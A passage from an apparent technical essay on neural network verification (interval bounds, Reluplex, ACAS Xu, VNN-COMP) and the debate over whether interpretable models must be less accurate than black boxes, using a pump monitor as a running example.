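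The designers of a pump monitor have an easier task because they can state what the monitor should do in terms of its readings. For example, they can require it to stop any pump that is both very hot and shaking hard, then try to prove that it does.

### Interval bounds on the pump network

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to verify a neural network, and *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most commonly applied method. An engineer starts with a range for each input, such as a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9, and works out a range for each quantity the network computes, in turn.

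Two rules are enough to bound the pump network's output. A sum is lowest when everything the network adds is at its lowest value and everything it subtracts is at its highest, and the reverse gives the highest sum. For the function max(0, x), applying the function to each end of the range of x gives the ends of the output range.

The pump network calculates h1 = max(0, t + v − 1) and h2 = max(0, t − 0.5), and shuts the pump down if 2·h1 + h2 is above 0.4. The table shows this calculation for two sets of pumps.

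| Quantity | Hot pumps that shake hard | Moderately warm pumps with less vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature t | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Vibration v | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| t + v − 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| h1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.1 |
| t − 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| h2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Score, 2·h1 + h2 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.3 |

The score is always at least 1.3 for the hot pumps and never above 0.3 for the others, so the network shuts down every hot pump and none of the others. Each set contains infinitely many pairs of readings, so no test programme could try them all, but the proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The method also takes little computation, about as much as four ordinary runs of the network according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

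The ranges in the table are exact because the pump network multiplies its readings and units only by positive weights. The lowest readings therefore always give the lowest score, and the highest readings give the highest.

### Why the bounds become loose

The interval method can be inconclusive when a network subtracts one quantity from another that depends on the same input. Suppose a different monitor used the same two units but stopped the pump when h1 − h2 exceeded 0.12. For the hot pumps, h1 is between 0.5 and 0.7 and h2 is between 0.3 and 0.4, so the interval method puts the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. Because the lower limit is below 0.12, the method doesn't prove that the monitor will stop the pump.

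In fact it always stops. Both units are above zero throughout this range, so the difference is (t + v − 1) − (t − 0.5), which simplifies to v − 0.5 and lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The interval method got a lower figure because it combined h1 at a temperature of 0.8 with h2 at 0.9, although both units always receive the same temperature. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this dependency problem with the expression x − x, which is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the expression between −1 and 1.

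A related problem gets worse with every layer. Suppose each layer takes a pair of numbers, drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and rotates it by 45 degrees about the centre. If the possible points fill an upright square around the centre, one layer turns it into a tilted square. Intervals can describe only upright rectangles, so the method has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one that is 1.41 times as wide as the original. Each further layer widens the calculated square by the same factor. After eight layers the true square has made a full turn, but the calculated one is 16 times as wide.

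Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect. Krukowski and colleagues proved that for random layers that preserve distances, as rotations do, the calculated range grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer, where n is the number of units in a layer. With 100 units the factor is about 8. Five such layers would make the calculated range about 32,000 times as wide as the input range, when it should be only about 8 times as wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured a similar effect in ordinary untrained networks, where the bounds became exponentially looser as the number of layers grew.

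Engineers can get tighter bounds by dividing the range and checking each part. In the example with h1 − h2, splitting the temperatures into 0.8 to 0.85 and 0.85 to 0.9 raises the calculated lower limit to 0.15 in both halves, enough to prove that the pump always stops. They can also keep track of which quantities share an input, so that the two temperatures cancel. Krukowski and colleagues got much tighter bounds this way, but the calculation takes longer.

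Another approach is to train the network so that simple bounds work well on it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that suitable training can make them tight. However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

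### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for network verification is ACAS Xu, a system under development to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because of the limited memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

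Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network scores each possible piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Probably no one would have read a 2-gigabyte table from beginning to end, so replacing it with a network probably made the system only slightly less readable. But a table has a finite number of entries, whereas a network also accepts any value between them. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this can't rule out a fault between the cases they tried.

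Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks a stated property. Reluplex relies on each unit computing max(0, x), which means a unit is either active and passes x on, or inactive and gives zero. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network linear, so standard methods can quickly check whether any input breaks the property. The pump network has only four combinations of states to check, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

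Reluplex avoids checking most of these combinations. It starts with trial values that may violate the rules of some units and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into a case where a unit is active and a case where it is inactive only after repairing that unit repeatedly. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest. If the search eliminates every possibility, the property is proved, because no input violates it.

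The table shows the main results. The times are totals for all the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
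| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | |
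| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

When a property is false, the search produces an input that breaks it, which engineers can examine. The last property listed failed on an input for which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The second property failed in 35 cases because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. This behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the stated property.

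### How hard verification is

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

For some of the test problems in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs, the designer turned logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks with one input per variable. An input that violates a network's stated property exists only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A program that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every logic problem of this type.

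No method can verify all such networks in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and doesn't determine how long a particular network will take to verify. Verification times for the ACAS Xu networks have fallen greatly.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the 13 programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, usually within about five seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above for all 45 networks in less than three seconds per network. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample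 to the property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had run out of time. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, since all three programs ran on graphics processors.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions. A selection of its results shows that network size predicted difficulty poorly.

| Task of the network | Parameters (weights and similar numbers) | Questions answered by α,β-CROWN |
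|---|---|---|
| Keeping a small drone stable | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of a mechanical component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The networks that estimate remaining life are the most similar to the pump monitor. Collins Aerospace supplied them, and they take in series of sensor measurements from a component that is wearing out. The 62 questions included whether the estimate stays in an expected range for given readings. Seven programs answered all of them, so verification looks practical for a monitor of this kind and size.

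The VGGNet16 result is less impressive than the number of parameters suggests, because the questions concerned only small changes to the pixels of chosen images. Nobody can specify the set of all photographs that show a dog. In another image task, the network had to recognise objects from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera will move much further.

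Training networks for verification does not remove the difficulty either. One network in the competition, trained in this way to classify small images, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the test images that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps of brightness out of 255. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 verification questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds, and for the worst network 14% were.

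Predictability is easier to prove when a system has few possible inputs. If the pump monitor rounded both readings to the nearest 0.01, there would be 101 × 101, or 10,201, possible pairs. A computer could run the network on all of them in a moment and produce a complete table of its decisions. This works for any kind of model, including one that nobody understands. But with five readings there would be about 10.5 billion combinations. Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the approach is practical only when the number of possible inputs is small.

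### What a proof leaves out

A reported proof may be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the winner could prove only 123 of them. The designers of that test had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a written proof that other software can check.

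Rounding creates a smaller gap. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds its results, so a score very close to the limit could fall on the wrong side when the network runs. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a margin between the score and the limit. The hot pumps score at least 1.3 against a limit of 0.4, so rounding can't affect that result.

#### Incomplete specifications

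A more serious problem is that a system can have all the proved properties and still be unsafe. The two sets of pumps in the interval calculation cover only 5% of the possible combinations of temperature and vibration. Both proofs are correct, but neither applies to a pump at a temperature of 0.72 with no vibration, which the network leaves running and the tree would stop. Someone has to decide what should happen in the other 95%, because verification software can't.

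Proving a property that sounds like safety may not prove that the system is safe. Reluplex proved that most of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. This property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of turns, how fast the aircraft respond, and what the networks advise next.

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the complete system prevents collisions. They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether the networks' advice could have led there, and usually found a case where it could within a minute. In one of them, the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks'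 advice turned it back into that path.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number the developers had used. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When they were at different altitudes and closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches contained none.

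Bak and Tran proved safety for an unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and angles before running the networks. In the original system, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second, so the earlier proofs do not show that the aircraft could not collide. These results concern an early prototype, and a system with such faults may still prevent far more collisions than it causes.

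#### Sensor faults

A proof about a network applies to its inputs, which may differ from the true state of the machine. Suppose a pump has a temperature of 0.85 and a vibration of 0.4. With correct readings, the network's score is 0.85 and it stops the pump. If the thermometer is stuck at 0.5, the readings fall within the second set in the interval calculation, where the network provably never stops a pump. The pump then keeps running and burns out, even though the proof is still valid.

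Engineers can allow for small errors by widening the ranges. If each sensor may be wrong by up to 0.05, the readings from the hot pumps lie between 0.75 and 0.95 for temperature and between 0.65 and 0.85 for vibration. The score is then between 1.05 and 2.05, so the network still stops all the hot pumps. This doesn't help with a stuck or disconnected sensor, whose error can be as large as the whole scale. To guard against that, the plant needs a second thermometer or a separate check on the first.

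#### Distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, can make a test result inaccurate without invalidating a proof. If a monitor fails on 1 pump in 1,000 during testing, that figure may be wrong for a plant whose pumps run hotter. A proof holds for every reading within a specified range, however rare, so it still applies to the hotter pumps unless their readings fall outside that range.

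Proved behaviour can also become wrong when conditions change. If the plant switches to a cheaper grease that breaks down at a temperature of 0.55, a pump at 0.58 with a vibration of 0.4 that was safe before will now be in danger. The network will still keep it running, as the proof guarantees.

Researchers can verify a network against a shift they can describe. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and programs must determine whether a classifier still reads them correctly. Six programs answered all 72 questions. But the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce, and someone had to think of slanting first. Similarly, a proof could have protected the pumps only if an engineer had thought of the grease beforehand.

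## Whether readable models must be less accurate than neural networks

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions depends on whether those models can match black boxes in accuracy. For a given task, data source and measure of error, let E be the lowest error that any model achieves on new cases, and let Eᵣ be the lowest error that any readable model achieves. Requiring a readable model then raises the lowest achievable error by Eᵣ − E. This difference can't be negative, because E is the lowest error among all models, including readable ones, so the dispute is about how large the difference usually is.

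Nobody can measure exactly how much requiring a readable model reduces accuracy, since nobody can try every model. Experiments compare the best models researchers have found, and a poor training method can make a whole family of models seem less accurate than it is. If an algorithm produces a decision tree that is wrong 9% of the time when a tree with 6% errors exists, the experiment overstates the reduction by 3 percentage points. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA published a chart in which methods perform worse the easier they are to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that comparing a tree-learning algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be a fair test of interpretable models.

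### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The 1984 algorithm is CART, which the statistician Leo Breiman helped create. Breiman also developed the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. In a 2001 paper, he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

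In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman probably had only two weak kinds of simple model in mind. One is the linear model, in which each extra year of age must change the predicted score by the same amount. A sensible model of criminal reoffending would let the risk fall with age and then level off. A generalised additive model can do this because it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, and people can still read the curves one at a time.

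The other weak kind is the tree that CART produces. CART chooses the split that looks best at each branch and doesn't check whether a different first split would give a better tree. Suppose a pump is in danger when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time. Splitting the records on either valve alone doesn't help, because half the pumps in each group are still in danger. A tree that checks both valves gets every case right, but CART may never find it. Newer programs search for the small tree that is best overall, and often finish within minutes. Rudin therefore thinks that Breiman attributed a limit of CART to trees in general.

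### The Rashomon set

Rudin's more general reply uses one of Breiman's own ideas. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the set of good models as follows:

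R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five levels. L(f) is the share of training examples that model f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the fewest errors, and θ is a chosen margin. If the best pump monitor in a class is wrong on 6% of the records and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every monitor in the class that is wrong on at most 7%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

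Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. The reason to expect many good models is noise, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two pumps with identical readings may fare differently because one has a hairline crack that no sensor detects.

An invented example shows the effect. Each of 101 monitors has a single temperature limit, ranging from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and the pumps' temperatures are spread evenly over the same scale. In the first case, a pump fails exactly when its temperature is above 0.7. In the second, a random 30% of pumps have the opposite outcome, so some hot pumps survive and some cool ones fail. The table gives error rates over all pumps, with θ set at 0.05.

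| | No noise | Chance reverses 30% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Error with a limit of 0.70 | 0% | 30% |
| Error with a limit of 0.75 | 5% | 32% |
| Limits within 5 points of the best | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Share of the 101 monitors | 11% | 25% |
| Standard error when engineers estimate the 0.75 monitor's error from 400 pumps | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |

Raising the limit from 0.70 to 0.75 loses 5 points without noise but only 2 with it. Noise makes every monitor worse, but it also makes them more alike, so more than twice as many fall within the margin.

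### From noise to a simple model

Semenova and colleagues describe how noise leads to simpler models in practice:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, as the last row of the table shows. They proved this for several kinds of noise.
2. The model that looks best on the training records is then more likely to owe its result to luck and to do worse on new cases. They proved a limit on this drop in performance, and the limit rises with the variance.
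3. The analyst notices the drop when testing on records held back from training, and switches to a simpler class of models. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, this kind of testing selected shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one. The researchers found this in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The analyst therefore has a good chance of finding an even simpler model that works well.

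*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains the geometric argument behind the last step. Each model is a point, and models with similar outputs are close together. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball must contain at least one simple model, so the set contains at least four. A larger set has room for more balls and so must contain more simple models. For trees, the assumption means that a shallow tree can give nearly the same outputs as a deep one.

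### Two conditions and a choice of measure

The argument holds only if there is enough noise to produce many good models and the simple class approximates the complex class well. Rudin accepts that vision and language tasks usually do not meet the first condition. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not a matter of chance, and very complex neural networks dominate tasks of this kind. The argument therefore fits risk scores for borrowers or prisoners much better than it fits a camera that has to detect a hand inside a press. For a pump monitor, the fit depends on the task. The argument is better suited to predicting whether a bearing will fail within a month, which depends partly on chance, than to detecting whether it is overheating now.

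Engineers must also choose the error measure carefully. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a dangerous pump and the best monitor makes no mistakes. With θ at 0.01, the Rashomon set includes the simplest possible monitor, one that never stops any pump, because it is wrong only 0.1% of the time. For a safety function, engineers should measure missed hazards and set a separate limit on false alarms. A simple model that matches a complex one on overall accuracy may do much worse on this measure.

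*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) suggests running several standard methods before searching for a simple model, to check whether the search is likely to succeed. If the methods all perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and it may be worth looking for a readable model in it. Similar results are only a clue, though, because several methods can also fail in the same way.

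### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret program that scores defendants' risk of re-arrest, is one of Rudin's main examples. An algorithm called CORELS learned the following rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
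- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes the training error plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. CORELS can discard large groups of lists without trying each one, and it proved in under a minute that no other list had a lower total for these data.

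According to Rudin, the two models are about equally good at identifying people who are arrested again, and they wrongly flag about the same share of those who are not. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The result shows that a long questionnaire may be no better than three short rules. To support the wider claim, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting re-arrest.

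### The FICO credit challenge

The 2018 challenge from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, is a more direct test. Entrants had to train a black box to predict which borrowers would default, then explain the model. The organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well, but one entry, an additive model that people could read, won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven methods using the 23 inputs in the data. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. The ± figures show the variation over ten test samples.

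| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Additive risk model with 2 layers | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 |

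The readable additive model scored highest, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between samples. Even simpler models did about as well. A tree with seven end points, which a program found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%, and an additive model with 11 inputs reached 72.3%.

The readable models lost little or no accuracy here. But every model was wrong about more than a quarter of the borrowers, so this is a noisy problem, where by Rudin's argument the loss should be small. A pump maker can't infer from this result what to expect with clean sensor data.

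In 2007, Rudin began working on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the 19th century. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the power engineers could read the models, they noticed problems in the data and corrected false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Readability can increase accuracy in such projects, since people use what they learn from one model to prepare better data for the next. Comparing models on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

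### TabArena

Broader evidence comes from benchmarks that test many methods on many datasets. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables of data, with between 500 and 250,000 training examples. They tuned most methods by trying the default settings and 200 random ones, and also combined models with different settings into an ensemble.

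TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating. For each pair of methods, the one with the lower error on a dataset wins. A lead of 400 points means a method should win about 10 times for each loss. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000 points. The ranking uses AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and other error measures for the remaining tasks.

The leading readable method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that uses many small trees to build a curve for each input and can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs. An EBM for the pump would have a temperature curve, a vibration curve and perhaps a map of how the two combine. The June 2026 ratings below come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, and the last column is calculated from them.

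| Method | Elo | Expected share of datasets on which it beats the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a pre-trained neural network | 1,673 | 91% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,433 | 72% |
| EBM | 1,272 | |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear models, tuned | 962 | 14% |

The best opaque models have since improved. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full table as of 31 October 2026. Two neural networks, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, lead with 1,957 and 1,948 points. LightGBM has 1,410, which puts it 547 points behind the leader, compared with 240 in June. If EBMs are still about 160 points behind LightGBM, Kumo-Tabular should beat them on about 98% of the datasets.

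These networks are tabular foundation models. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table of examples, the networks predict the missing answers without further training. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, because they could not. The current ranking is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least if it is meant to apply to tabular data in general.

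### How large the differences are

Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another but not by how much, so a network that is very slightly better on every dataset would have a huge lead. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged across datasets. LightGBM's improvability in October was 17%. On a dataset where LightGBM has an AUC of 0.90, an error of 0.10, a typical winner would therefore have an AUC of about 0.917. This may exaggerate the difference, because the winner is chosen from 99 entries after the results are known, and some winners will have been lucky.

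Studies that report average performance find smaller gaps than the ratings suggest. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a compact readable model on 24 real and 16 artificial datasets. Its AUC was on average within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted trees, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts for a person to inspect. EBMs did slightly better than the compact model but were much larger. The compact model did worse when the outcome depended on three or more inputs in combination. Rudin's second condition fails in those cases because a simple class that handles only pairs of inputs cannot approximate the more complex rule.

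Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls this strong evidence against the trade-off. But even without a strict trade-off, readable models may match black boxes on some tasks and be less accurate on most. The comparison also predates the networks that now lead TabArena.

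The leading readable models may be difficult to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM curves are often so jagged that people cannot compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's model adds up 15 smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. In a test on bicycle rentals, an EBM with one curve per input had a typical error of 99.8, and adding terms for pairs of inputs reduced it to 49.4. Koike's model had an error of 66.0. Much of the accuracy in this test came from combinations of inputs, and making those combinations easy to read lost part of that gain. TabArena's EBM rating raises a similar problem because it applies to a combination of many EBMs, each with its own curves.

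Designers can't easily predict from a dataset's general features, such as its size or missing values, whether neural networks or tree-based models will perform better on it. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, examined hundreds of these features across the 51 datasets in TabArena. None reliably indicated when neural networks would perform better, although 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern. For a particular pump, engineers would have to train both kinds of model on its data and compare them.

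### Networks designed to be readable

Designers might not have to choose between accuracy and readability if a network could have both. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) attempt to build such a network in *XNNTAB*. They first train an ordinary network, then a second component that separates the activity of its last hidden layer into many features, only some of which are active for any one record. Another program looks for a short rule that describes the records that activate each feature. The model's final score is a weighted sum of the features. The table compares macro F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for each class and then average the results over the classes. A perfect macro F1 score is 1.

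| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of adults | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam email | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Ratings of cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
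| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |

XNNTab performs about as well as the ordinary network on all seven datasets, but it is only partly readable. Its rules come from a post-hoc step and do not fully describe the features. One feature in the income data has the rule "female, at most 18 years old and working under 24.5 hours a week", but only 24% of the records that strongly activate the feature fit this rule. Someone who worked out the score from the rules alone would therefore often get a different answer from the model's. The number of rules also makes decisions hard to follow, since a person has to consider an average of 19 features per decision for credit risk and 115 for forest type.

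On the three datasets about people's finances, the better of the two older methods, logistic regression and the tree, trails XGBoost by 0.015 to 0.028. On the other four, the gap ranges from 0.036 to 0.190 and is largest for hand gestures. Rudin's argument would lead us to expect this pattern if human behaviour is noisier than physical measurements. But seven datasets are too few to settle the question, and better trees or an EBM might have closed some of the gap.

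### Readable models for images

A short list of rules about pixels would be useless for images, so researchers have to define readability differently. Rudin describes networks that learn prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network might compare the bird's head with the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow, do the same for the throat and feathers, and add up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they are not post-hoc explanations. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

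Based on results like these, Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even the most difficult vision benchmarks had interpretable solutions. They saw no reason to expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to perform worse than a black box. That expectation goes well beyond the evidence, because a surgeon has to act on living tissue as well as label images. The prototypes also make only the last stage of the network readable. A person can see which prototype the network matched to part of an image, but ordinary opaque layers determine how similar the two are. If glare on the lens made a worker's glove resemble a metal part, an inspector could see the mistaken match but could not have predicted it from the prototypes.

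### Copying a network into a tree

Designers can also train a network first and then use it to teach a readable model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this for control tasks in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their method, VIPER, starts with a network that has learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The network also estimates how well things will turn out after each possible action. VIPER then works as follows:

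1. Run the network, record the situations it encounters and its actions, and train a decision tree to imitate it.
2. Let the tree control the system. Its mistakes will lead to situations the network never encountered. Record these and ask the network what it would have done in them.
3. Add the new examples to the old ones and train another tree, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
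4. Repeat this many times and keep the tree that controls the system best.

The weight in the third step is the difference between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions. If the network estimates a result of 100 for stopping a pump and 20 for keeping it running, that situation gets a weight of 80. If the estimates are 100 and 98, the weight is 2, because a mistake would hardly matter. A small tree can't copy every decision, so the weights help it copy the ones that matter most.

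Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on two versions of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. In each case the tree performed as well as the network. The trees were also simple enough for them to prove useful properties, including that one would never lose a simplified version of Pong and that another would keep the pole stable. Rudin's criticism that imitations can misrepresent the opaque model does not apply here, because the tree replaces the network.

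The method has drawbacks. The tree needs inputs with a clear meaning, so the Pong trees received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the image on the screen. A robot with a camera would still need an opaque network to find the positions of objects, and the proofs would not cover that network's errors. Training must also include the situations that the tree's own mistakes cause, which requires a good simulator when the machinery is dangerous. If the original network has learned something wrong, the tree is likely to copy it. The tasks were also small, and on a harder one, a tree that matched the network might be too large to read.

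### A break-even calculation

When a readable model does perform worse, the designer has to decide whether being able to inspect it makes up for the difference. Suppose engineers test two monitors on 10,000 hazardous events. The readable one misses 130 and the opaque one misses 100, and both give the same number of false alarms. The readable monitor is the safer choice only if inspection lets engineers correct the faults behind more than 30 of its misses, or about 23% of them.

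Engineers can improve the opaque monitor too. If further testing and retraining reduces its misses from 100 to 85, inspection must prevent more than 45 of the readable monitor's misses for that monitor to do better. Engineers should therefore spend the same time and money on improving each monitor before comparing them.

The difference of 30 is uncertain. If engineers tested the monitors on separate sets of 10,000 events, the 95% range for the true difference would run from almost 0 to about 60. Testing both on the same events usually narrows the range. For example, if both monitors miss the same 90 events, and the readable one misses 40 others while the opaque one misses 10 others, the range is 16 to 44.

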